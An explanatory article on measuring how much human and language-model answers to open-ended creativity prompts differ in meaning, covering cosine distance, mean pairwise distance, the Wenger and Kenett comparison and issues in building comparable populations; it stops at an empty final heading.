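# Measuring how much human and AI responses to the same prompt differ in meaning

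## What is being compared, and the basic measurement

An open-ended prompt is one that many different answers would satisfy, such as a request for a metaphor or for an unusual use of a shoe. In recent years, psychologists and computer scientists have given such prompts both to people and to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see which group's answers differ more from one another. The result depends a good deal on how they measure the difference between two texts.

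Many of these studies use the Alternative Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) asked people and models to imagine receiving an object, such as a book, and list up to ten uses for it. (A later version of their study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.) Suppose three people answer "doorstop", "fly swatter" and "kindling", the examples in *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, a Duke University article about the study. Three models give the invented answers "a stand for a laptop", "something to raise a monitor" and "a riser for a desk lamp". Each person or model is a responder, and all the answers that one group gives to one prompt form a response pool. The human pool contains three ideas, while the model pool contains only one, which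 is to use the book to raise something. The measurement has to capture this difference in pools far too large to read.

### One answer and a whole pool

Individual originality is how unusual a single answer is, scored without regard to the other answers in its pool. Wenger and Kenett compute it from the distance in meaning between the object's name and the words of the answer, while other researchers ask human judges to rate novelty. Either way, an answer gets the same score whether one responder gives it or a hundred do. Population-level diversity is how much the answers in a pool differ from one another, so it can't be measured from a single answer.

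One pool of responses can have higher average originality than another but less variety. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School give the example of a sprinkler made from a tennis racket and a garden hose in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. If five responders all propose this sprinkler, and judges scoring each proposal separately give it 8 out of 9 for novelty every time, the pool averages 8 but contains only one idea. If five other responders propose five different inventions that score 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, their pool averages 6. In a similar real case, Meincke and his co-authors asked people to invent a toy from a brick and a fan with ChatGPT's help, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

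Psychologists also use a kind of score that falls between the two. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) explains that social-rarity measures rate an idea by how rarely it occurs in a reference population. Such a score belongs to one answer but depends on the population, so a model's "sprinkler" might be rare among human answers but common among other models' answers.

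### From two texts to a distance

To compare meanings by computer, researchers usually turn each answer into a sentence embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text. The embedding model is separate from the language models under study, and its developers typically train it on pairs of related texts. One that Wenger and Kenett use, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a text into 384 numbers, whether the text is one word or a short paragraph. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, but texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

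Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **x** and **y** it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of 384 and were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator would be 12 + 12 = 24, each length would be 5, and the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every entry of one vector would not change this value, because similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 in this example. These values have no fixed meaning across embedding models, so 0.7 from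 one model may mean something quite different from 0.7 from another.

A pool of answers yields one distance for every pair, and the simplest summary is their average. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, who catalogued 21 embedding-based measures of diversity, identify this mean pairwise distance as the one that researchers use most. For *n* responders whose answers have embeddings **x**₁ to **x**ₙ,

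$$\text{mean pairwise distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)\bigr)$$

The sum takes in each pair once, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs: 3 for three responders, 4,950 for a hundred.

The *Usage* page of the documentation for Sentence Transformers, a software library that computes embeddings, gives real values for a small example with three sentences: "The weather is lovely today", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium". They could be three people's answers to a request for a sentence about their day.

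| Pair | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| lovely weather, sunny outside | 0.6660 | 0.3340 |
| lovely weather, drove to the stadium | 0.1046 | 0.8954 |
| sunny outside, drove to the stadium | 0.1411 | 0.8589 |

The mean pairwise distance is (0.3340 + 0.8954 + 0.8589)/3 = 0.696. If the third person had also written about the sunshine, with a similarity of 0.6660 to each of the others, the mean would have been 0.334. Some studies instead report the average similarity, which is 1 minus the average distance (0.304 for the three original sentences). A reader has to check which measure a paper uses, because a high average similarity means a low average distance.

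Each pair must contain responses from two different responders. Software that returns the full grid of similarities also compares each text with itself, along the diagonal, and the distance there is always 0. Averaging all nine cells of the grid in this example would lower the distance from 0.696 to 0.464. If one person gives several answers to a prompt, it is also a mistake to pair those answers with each other, because the average then partly reflects how much that person's own ideas vary.

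### Repeated answers, different models, different people

The same formula is used for several comparisons that are often confused. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish intra-model similarity, which is measured among repeated answers from one model, from inter-model similarity, which is measured among answers from different models. They gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. Intra-model similarity is high if one model repeatedly writes that time is a river, and inter-model similarity is also high if models from different companies all use that metaphor.

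Models can each give repetitive answers without resembling one another, as when one always answers "river", another always answers "thief" and a third always answers "candle". But under cosine similarity, models whose own answers vary widely cannot closely match each other on average. Apart from sampling noise, the average similarity between two models' answers is at most the geometric mean of the average similarities within each model. If the average similarity within each model is 0.5, the average between the two models cannot exceed 0.5.

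Pooling all the answers blurs the distinction between comparisons within a model and comparisons between models. The 25 models with 50 answers each give 1,250 answers and 780,625 pairs. Of these pairs, 750,000 contain answers from two different models and only 30,625 contain two answers from the same model. An average over all pairs would therefore be almost entirely an inter-model figure, and a single highly repetitive model would barely affect it.

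The third comparison is among answers from different people. Intra-model similarity has no exact human counterpart, because a person who answered the same prompt fifty times would remember the earlier attempts, whereas a model in a fresh session normally has no record of them. A study may therefore count each independent session with a model as a separate responder and compare fifty sessions with fifty people. Azad and Baten use this approach to compare repeated answers from one model with answers from people, which corresponds to everyone consulting the same chatbot. Wenger and Kenett instead take one set of answers from each of several companies' models, which corresponds to people each consulting a different chatbot. Either design can be the right choice, but a result for one situation does not establish what happens in the other.

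Some studies have no human group. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compare models from different providers across three years of releases, using one answer per model to each prompt. This lets them follow a trend among models, but they acknowledge that a single answer is a small sample of what a model might write. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues also lack human answers to their prompts. Without human answers, a study can show how much models resemble each other, but not whether they do so more than people would.

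### Many users, few models

The concern behind this work is scale. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to figures that Patel and colleagues cite, and a handful of companies supply most of the popular systems. Schaeffer and colleagues, who are critical of much of the evidence, say that collective human expression could shrink over time if billions of people use language models for creative work and the models converge on a narrow range of responses.

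Azad and Baten describe an idea as a resource that loses value when many others produce something similar. Let Δ be the extra overlap between two answers from the same model, compared with two answers from unaided people. If *X* other people use that model, and each is an independent chance of overlap, the probability of at least one excess overlap is about 1 − e^(−*X*Δ). With Δ at 0.1, this is 63% for 10 other users and 99% for 50. The formula assumes independence for simplicity and does not account for people editing the model's answers, but it shows why a difference that looks modest between two answers might matter in a large population.

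Much of the research refers back to an experiment on AI-assisted stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups, one of which worked alone. Writers in the second group could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and writers in the third could request up to five. A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories before learning that some writers had had access to AI.

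Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for the audience and prospects of publication. Access to one idea brought smaller gains of 5.4% and 3.7%. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average vector of all the other stories in its group and multiplied the cosine by 100. This is centroid similarity, which is closely related to mean pairwise distance but not the same. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on a 100-point scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Its direction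 is more certain because writers were randomly assigned to groups.

Doshi and Hauser liken the outcome to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model, but the stories become more alike if all writers use it. But every idea in the experiment came from GPT-4 in response to one fixed request, so the loss of variety might have been specific to that model or to that way of using it. Wenger and Kenett examined the first possibility by testing models from many companies. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) addresses the second, and argues that the narrowing results from how the interaction is designed rather than from an inherent limit of the models.

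Writers who are shown an AI idea are also a different kind of responder from a model answering alone. Comparing people directly with models measures how varied the models' own responses are. Measuring how much of that variety, or lack of it, carries over into people's final writing requires an experiment like this one, where people write after seeing an AI idea.

### Content and form

These comparisons are all meant to measure differences in ideas, but an embedding is computed from words. An answer's content is what it says, and its form is how it says it, including wording, length, grammar and layout. Two answers can have nearly the same content with hardly a word in common, as with "Grind the brick up to make dye" and "a red pigment, from the dust." They can also share a form but propose different uses for the brick, as with "Using it as a doorstop" and "using it as a hammer."

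The form of responses can make them seem more similar or more different in meaning than they are. Wenger and Kenett give the example of models that all answer in four words with a verb ending in "-ing". These answers may score as similar because of their shared form, whatever uses they propose. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* that language models can vary their wording while repeating a small set of underlying ideas, so a pool of their responses may look more diverse in meaning than it is. Human answers also vary in form. Among those for "shoe" that Azad and Baten used, one is "We can use a shoe as a hamster bed" and another is "As a doorstop". The two differ in content, but some of the distance between their embeddings may come from one being a full sentence and the other a fragment.

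## One comparison from start to finish: 102 people and seven language models

Wenger and Kenett faced this problem of form when they compared people with models from many companies. They tested in several ways whether the structure of the answers, rather than the ideas in them, had produced their result. The distances and controls below come from their January 2025 preprint. The published version has the same 102 people, 22 models and three tasks, according to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost.

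### Three tasks with short answers

The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could differ in plot, tone and style at once, so it is hard to tell what a distance between two of them reflects. Wenger and Kenett instead used standard creativity tests with short answers. Patel and colleagues, a later team that includes Wenger, explain that such tests make differences between ideas easier to isolate because all responders work under the same constraints. However, the findings may not carry over to other creative work, such as drawing or composing music.

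The objects in the Alternative Uses Task were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. The second task, Forward Flow, tests how people associate ideas. The responder gets a starting word, such as "candle" or "snow", and repeatedly writes the next word that comes to mind. An example chain from Duke University runs from "fire" through "candle", "wax", "hair", "comb", "honey" and "bee" to "stripes" and "zebra". People could add up to 20 words, while the prompt for models asked for at least 22. The third task, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in all their meanings and uses. It excludes proper nouns and technical terms.

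People and models received nearly the same instructions, and most of the differences concern the format of the answer. One difference in the Alternative Uses Task may matter more. People were asked for "creative uses" of the object and models for "uses", so only the people had a reason to avoid obvious answers.

### The people and the models

Wenger and Kenett recruited the 102 people through Prolific, an online platform for survey research. They screened out bots and made sure all participants passed basic attention checks.

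They tested 22 models but used only seven, each from a different developer, in the main comparison of diversity: AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, Google's Gemini 1.5, Cohere's Command R Plus, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi 3 medium. Models from one company might resemble one another because they share training data or methods, so including several could have made models in general look more uniform than they are. All seven date from 2024, and Patel and colleagues found that newer models' answers are even closer together. All seven are also commercial models trained to follow safety and conversational guidelines. Models without that training might behave differently, though few people use them.

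### From a list to a distance

Suppose one person's uses for a book are "use it as a doorstop", "swat a fly" and "kindling". Wenger and Kenett remove punctuation and stopwords, which are common words such as "it", "as" and "a" that carry little meaning. They join the rest into one string, "use doorstop swat fly kindling", which the embedding model turns into one vector. Each distance therefore compares two responders' whole lists rather than two ideas, which affects how large the distance is.

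Seven models give 21 pairs of lists per prompt, and 102 people give up to 5,151. Each group's mean pairwise distance is taken over the pairs from all prompts in a task. Removing stopwords removes some differences in form, since "use it as a doorstop" becomes "use doorstop", but lists can still differ in the number of uses, choice of verbs or amount of detail.

### Similar originality, lower diversity

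Wenger and Kenett also scored the originality of each answer separately, so that they could tell whether any difference in diversity came from one group simply giving better answers. For Forward Flow, the score measures how far each word is in meaning from all the words before it. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the *i*th and *j*th words, a chain of *n* words scores

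$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} d(i,j)$$

As an example with invented distances, suppose "candle" is 0.4 from "fire", and "wax" is 0.7 from "fire" and 0.3 from "candle". The second word then scores 0.4, the third scores the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5, and the chain scores 0.45. The Divergent Association score is the average distance among a responder's own ten words, so a responder can get a high score for ten unrelated nouns even if every other responder lists the same ten. If everyone also listed those nouns in the same order, the pool's diversity would be zero.

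| Task | Originality, models | Originality, people | Mean pairwise distance, models | Mean pairwise distance, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Wenger and Kenett describe the two groups as roughly equal in originality. To judge the size of a difference, they divide it by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within the groups. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Models lead by only 0.1 on Alternative Uses, but people lead by a medium 0.52 on Forward Flow, and models lead by a nearly large 0.77 on Divergent Association. "Roughly equal" therefore fits the first task but not the third. *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, heise's April 2026 news report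 on the published version, gives the same order on each task. But the order on Divergent Association may depend on who takes part. Patel and colleagues cite a much larger study, with 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, in which people scored slightly higher.

The differences in diversity are much larger. People's responses are more diverse than the models' on all three tasks, with effect sizes of 2.2 for Alternative Uses, 2.0 for Forward Flow and 1.4 for Divergent Association. Wenger and Kenett report extremely small p-values, but they treat the pairs as independent in their tests, even though each model appears in six of the 21 pairs for a prompt.

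Part of the explanation is that the models used the same words. Wenger and Kenett counted the words that different responders had in common and found far more overlap among models than among people. A single model can also repeat itself. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) found in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its Divergent Association lists. In that task and in Forward Flow, the words are the whole answer, so a shared word is shared content. In the Alternative Uses Task, a shared word might be an idea, such as "doorstop", or mostly a matter of phrasing, such as "making".

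### Checks on the people, the models and the instructions

Wenger and Kenett made their further checks mostly on the Alternative Uses Task. People recruited online might have used chatbots to answer, which would probably have made the human answers more alike and the measured gap smaller than the true one. To check that their participants were not unusual, they compared them with people from earlier studies: 92 for Alternative Uses, 146 for Forward Flow and 141 for Divergent Association. The earlier participants had higher originality on all three tasks. Their answers varied slightly more than the new participants' on Alternative Uses and slightly less on the other two, so using the older data would widen the gap on Alternative Uses and narrow it somewhat on the others.

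Another check compared the unrelated models with five versions of Meta's Llama, using ten objects instead of five. The mean distance was 0.445 among the unrelated models and 0.441 among the Llama models, so models from different companies were hardly more varied than models from one company. Dolan reports that the published study found models from the same company to be more alike, but the preprint's difference of 0.004 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Wenger suspects that models resemble one another because their developers train them on roughly the same text from the internet. The Llama result is consistent with this, but five models from one company are not much evidence, and the study did not vary the training data.

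Wenger and Kenett also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. In the baseline, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. In two other versions they asked for imaginative answers, and in the stronger of these they also promised $200 for the highest score on a creativity assessment. In a fourth, they asked for bland, unoriginal answers.

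| System prompt | Originality | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| More creative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Very creative | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Not creative | 0.702 | 0.492 |

None of these prompts brought the models close to the human distance of 0.738, and Wenger and Kenett conclude that system prompts do not substantially improve diversity. But the strongest prompt did close 42% of the gap. It is unclear why, because asking for bland answers also increased diversity, by 0.033. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the baseline instruction in any way.

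The people had been asked to be creative but the baseline models had not, so the "more creative" models may be a fairer comparison. Using them reduces the gap from 0.279 to 0.235, so the missing word "creative" probably explains only a modest part of the gap.

The published version also reports a test of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. According to Dolan, raising it made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. A large distance between answers therefore doesn't by itself show that they contain usable ideas, because two strings of nonsense can also be far apart.

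### Matching the length of the answers

The remaining controls deal with the structure of the Alternative Uses answers. Wenger and Kenett's first prompt asked for "short sentences or phrases" and gave "write a poem; fly a kite; walk a dog" as an example of the format, but models still gave longer uses than people did. Longer answers can score as more similar just because they contain more words, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' answers were about as long as the people's.

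The second version said that single words were acceptable and shortened the examples to "write; fly a kite; walk dog". The third still allowed single words but dropped the examples. It produced about the same proportion of one-word uses as people gave, and Wenger and Kenett chose it for their main comparison. They then made a stricter comparison using only the one-word uses from both groups.

| Alternative Uses answers | Distance, models | Distance, people | Gap |
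|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.427 | 0.738 | 0.311 |
| Second wording | 0.466 | 0.738 | 0.272 |
| Third wording | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.279 |
| Third wording, one-word uses only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 0.142 |

Changing from the first wording to the third reduced the gap by 0.032, or about a tenth. Length had a proportionally larger effect on originality. Models led people by 0.048 with the first wording but by only 0.015 with the third, so about two-thirds of their apparent advantage disappeared when they gave shorter answers.

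Wenger and Kenett conclude that structure has a small effect on diversity and that the models' answers are similar because of their substance. The three wordings support this conclusion with respect to length. The one-word comparison is harder to reconcile with it, because the gap falls by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142, as does the effect size, from 2.2 to 1.1.

### Why the gap halves with one-word answers

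Structure may matter more than Wenger and Kenett allow. If models tend to phrase their uses in similar ways, removing the phrases should increase the distances among models more than those among people. Removing them raised the models' mean distance by 0.249 and the people's by 0.112. If shared phrasing were the whole explanation for the models' larger increase, it would account for about half of the original gap.

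But the comparison also changes which ideas are left. For a fork, it would keep "comb" and drop "dig small holes for seeds". One-word uses may be more or less varied than longer ones, and this could differ between people and models. Dropping the longer uses also shortens each list, and shorter lists may score as more different whatever ideas they contain, which is the reverse of Wenger and Kenett's own warning about longer answers. The increase among people, from 0.738 to 0.850, fits this explanation, because a habit of phrasing that only models share could not have caused it.

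How much the gap shrinks also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. When distances are already high, there is less room for a large difference between groups. For the full lists, similarity (1 minus distance) is 0.541 among the models and 0.262 among the people, a ratio of 2.1. For one-word uses, the figures are 0.292 and 0.150, a ratio of 1.9. The difference is therefore about half as large for one-word uses, although the ratio is nearly the same. Neither calculation is clearly the right one, because two unrelated answers would not necessarily have a cosine similarity of zero.

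A gap of 0.142 remains when every use is a single word, so neither differences in the number of words per use nor phrases built on the same pattern can explain the whole gap. The effect size of 1.1 is still large by the usual convention. The other two tasks, whose answers are all single words, also support Wenger and Kenett. The gap is 0.154 for Divergent Association and 0.301 for Forward Flow, which is larger than the gap for full Alternative Uses lists. Models' answers can evidently be much less varied than people's even without shared phrasing, although this does not show how much phrasing contributes in a different task.

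Wenger and Kenett intended the one-word comparison to eliminate the effects of structure completely, but it does not, because even single-word answers can differ in form. One responder might write "digging" and another "shovel" for nearly the same use. *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation*, a study of the scientific concepts that models propose, warns that semantic distance depends on writing style, vocabulary and the organisation of the text. The study concerns much longer answers, but its point about vocabulary also applies to single words. More importantly, the comparison changes the form of the answers, the selection of ideas and the length of the lists all at once, so it cannot show how much of the original gap came from any one of them. Models were still less varied than people under this control, but this does not show that structure has only a small effect.

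A researcher can avoid discarding answers by fixing their form in advance. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) does this for models by asking for uses of a rope as verb phrases of one to five words, without explanations. To compare models with people this way, a study would have to give people the same limit and ask both groups for the same number of uses.

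## Assembling comparable groups of people and models

A shared answer format removes only one difference between people and models. To make the two groups comparable, a researcher must also decide what counts as one machine responder and which people to compare it with, and either choice can change the result.

### What counts as a machine population

A machine population is a set of model answers that a researcher treats as coming from separate responders. Researchers build one by asking different models, asking one model repeatedly in fresh sessions, or giving one model a different persona each time. A persona describes a person for the model to imitate, such as "You are an elementary school teacher" (Yao, *More Is Not More*, 2026).

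| One responder is | Question that the pool answers |
|---|---|
| One model from each of several developers | How varied would answers be if people each consulted a different chatbot? |
| One fresh session with the same model | How varied would answers be if everyone consulted the same chatbot? |
| One session with a model imitating a particular person | Can a model stand in for a varied group of people? |

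A pool with one model per developer, like the seven that Wenger and Kenett compared, is small, so the result depends heavily on the one answer each model happens to give. In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) ran the Divergent Association Task 100 times on each of 14 models, in separate sessions with default settings. GPT-4.5 scored above the human average in 94 sessions and below it in six. Across all the models, scores ranged from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th.

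These scores show that one session can misrepresent a model. They do not measure how much the model's sessions differ from one another, because each score depends only on the words in a single list.

### Variety between responders and within one list

Between-responder diversity is how much answers vary from one responder to another, while within-responder diversity is how much one responder's answers vary. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) measured the two separately. In the study, 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each proposed ten fitness products, and the researchers classified every idea by health goal, psychological appeal and product type.

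To measure diversity between responders, the study compared only their first ideas. Two people's first ideas differed on an average of 2.39 of the three dimensions, compared with 1.55 for two GPT-4o sessions. To measure diversity within responders, the study counted how many new categories each further idea added. The average was 1.02 for both people and sessions, so someone using the model alone would have no reason to notice a lack of variety.

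A score that mixes the two kinds of diversity can hide this. Suppose five sessions all list the same ten uses for a brick, and two different uses on the list are 0.8 apart on average. Comparing every use from one session with every use from another gives 100 pairs. Ten of them match exactly, so the mean distance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Five people who list fifty different uses, also 0.8 apart on average, score 0.80. The scores are close even though the people supplied fifty ideas and the sessions only ten. Leaving out pairs from the same responder, as this calculation does, does not solve the problem. A researcher can instead compare only first ideas, or turn each whole list into one vector, as Wenger and Kenett did. Both methods give identical lists a distance of zero.

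### Real differences or shared uncertainty

Answers can also vary across a population whose members do not really differ. Suppose a hundred people name the colour they associate with the word "obligation", and they choose many different colours. Each person may have a settled association that few others share, or they may all be guessing and might choose another colour if asked again. The answers may vary equally in both cases. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, argue that variability across a population can be a flawed measure of conceptual diversity, by which they mean differences in how individuals represent a subject.

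They therefore compare the variability of the population with the variability of each individual. Their human data come from an earlier experiment in which people chose a colour for each of 199 words from a set of 88, and later chose again. For a word *w* and a set *S* of responders, the measure is

$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\lvert \Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\rvert}{\sqrt{2}}$$

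Here Δ*E* is the perceptual difference between two colours. The internal value compares one responder's two choices, and the population value compares choices by different responders. If everyone guesses from the same range of colours, the two values are about equal and the measure is near zero. If the population value is 40 and a responder's internal value is 12, that responder contributes 28/√2, or about 20.

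Murthy and colleagues then simulated 150 people with each of ten open models and asked for two colours per word. The human average was 15.82, and no simulated population reached it. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than raising the temperature or adding personas did. This suggests that the personas were not reproducing the differences between real people.

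A second task used questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A statistical model grouped responders by their patterns of answers and estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. It was very low for most simulated populations. The few that reached the human level came from models without alignment training, which adjusts a model using human or AI judgements of which answers are better. Models with this training were generally less diverse on both tasks.

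All ten models are small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each, and Murthy and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently. The colour task was not perfectly matched either, because people clicked on colours while models wrote colour codes. But their distinction also applies to creativity studies. Wenger and Kenett took one list per person for each object, so their distances cannot show whether people's ideas differ consistently or whether each person would give a different list on another day. This matters if a researcher wants to conclude that people think differently from one another, but not if the question is only how varied the answers are.

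### Giving both groups the same task

People and models should get the same prompt, including any word that asks for creativity. Haase and colleagues found that asking models for creative rather than practical uses of an object raised their average originality from about the 63rd percentile of human scores to the 71st. Naming the Divergent Association Task in the prompt raised scores on that test from the 53rd percentile to the 60th, but one model did significantly worse. Because the effect differs between models, researchers cannot correct for different wording by subtracting a fixed amount.

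People and models should also get the same help with the task. Deng and colleagues object that many studies give models a technique for producing varied ideas but don't give it to the people in the comparison. When Deng and colleagues told both groups to draft short ideas and then revise them, the models' lists became more varied but the people's did not.

Both groups should also give the same number of ideas, which needs checking after the answers are collected. Haase and colleagues asked models for 100 uses at a time, and many gave fewer. Personas can also change the number. In Yao's study of answers to 100 opinion questions, models expressed an average of 338 opinions per question without personas and 204 with the most detailed ones. When Yao compared samples of equal size, the answers with the most detailed personas contained more distinct kinds of opinion, but simply counting the kinds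 in each full set could have obscured this.

Comparability also depends on whether people and models can see their earlier answers. A person listing ten uses can look back to avoid repetition, but a model that receives ten separate requests has no access to its previous answers. Deng and colleagues therefore kept each session's earlier ideas in the conversation, just as people could see their own on the screen.

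People or models that see one another's answers no longer respond independently. Yao tested personas in separate requests, in three-round interviews and in three-round discussions among five personas. Compared with no persona, the most detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% in separate requests and 82% in interviews, but by only 15% in discussions. A study that compared people working alone with models in discussion would therefore confound the effect of using models with the effect of group discussion.

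### Temperature and unusable answers

Raising the temperature does little to create a varied population within the range where models still write sensibly. Yao found a negligible difference between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of different category combinations among 990 ideas rose from 89 to 97, while people reached 209. At 2.0, much of the output was too garbled to classify.

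Researchers should still report the temperature, because the default varies by model. The defaults were 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the three model families that Murthy and colleagues tested. Researchers cannot set the temperature of some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers also need a rule for removing gibberish and other unusable answers, preferably one they set before calculating any distances. But the answers that remain may not be representative. Murthy and colleagues excluded answers without a valid colour code, and they left two models out of the colour results because those models gave so many invalid answers.

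Researchers also exclude some human participants. Wenger and Kenett screened out 12 of their initial 114, and Deng and colleagues dropped 22 of 121 for spending more than a tenth of the session away from the survey. These exclusions could raise or lower the measured diversity of human responses, since a careless person might give strange answers or only the most obvious ones.

### People who submit AI-written answers

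If people recruited online use a chatbot to answer, some of the responses counted as human will be machine-written. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that published estimates of how common this is range from 0% to 35%, all based on self-reports or error-prone detection methods. They instead compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with the same people's Prolific records.

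About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The rate may be higher for creative writing than for the average study. Sehgal and colleagues could not see whether people used other chatbots, but the people they studied used ChatGPT at least weekly and might rely on it more than most. They are unsure whether their estimate is too high or too low overall.

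The recruitment platform makes a large difference to how many participants appear to use AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. Judging mainly by copying and pasting and by participants' own reports, they suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They suspected nobody in another group of 50 on Prolific, whom they had asked not to use AI, but the groups were too small to show that the request reduced AI use.

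Xu and Malkin found an average cosine similarity of 0.535 among suspected AI answers to one question and 0.347 among the others. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI use could distort a human pool. If a share *p* of the answers comes from AI, the average similarity of the mixed pool is at most about

$$\bigl((1-p)\sqrt{0.347}+p\sqrt{0.535}\bigr)^2$$

This uses the same geometric-mean limit as for the similarity between two models' answers. If 1% of the answers came from AI, similarity would rise from 0.347 to at most 0.349, and if 8% did, to at most 0.361. At 83.7%, it could reach 0.502, most of the way to the level of the AI answers. The suspected AI answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, which may account for some of their similarity. Contamination at the levels found on Prolific would change a human average only slightly, and it would shrink a human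 lead in diversity rather than create one.

Removing suspected AI answers can introduce the opposite error. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 31.8% named high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of it. Excluding human answers because they resemble one another will increase the measured diversity of the human pool. Evidence from how participants behave, such as pasting text or leaving the survey page, avoids this circularity.

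Another option is to use answers written before chatbots were common, as Wenger and Kenett did for their additional human data. But those answers are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

### Language background among 644 writers

The diversity of human responses also depends on who takes part. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 318 native English speakers and 326 native speakers of 34 other languages. Each participant wrote metaphors for four experiences, including a boring class and a messy room, in the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

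The writers were randomly divided into three groups. The first worked alone. The second received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation. The third wrote their own metaphors and received suggestions only for the explanations. To discourage other use of AI, the survey displayed a warning when writers switched to another tab or window and ended the session if they switched again, which happened 65 times.

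Dong and Yakura measured the centroid similarity of the metaphors without their explanations, so lower values mean more diversity.

| Writers | Alone | AI-suggested metaphors | AI-suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other native languages | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Among people working alone, non-native speakers wrote slightly more varied metaphors than native speakers. A study limited to native speakers would therefore set a slightly easier standard for models to meet. Weaker writing does not seem to explain the extra variety, because independent raters gave the two groups similar scores.

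AI-suggested metaphors made both groups' answers more alike, while AI-suggested explanations had little effect on the metaphors. The difference between the language groups was too small to detect among writers who received metaphors from AI, but a direct test of whether the suggestions had narrowed that difference was inconclusive.

### Simulating the same writers

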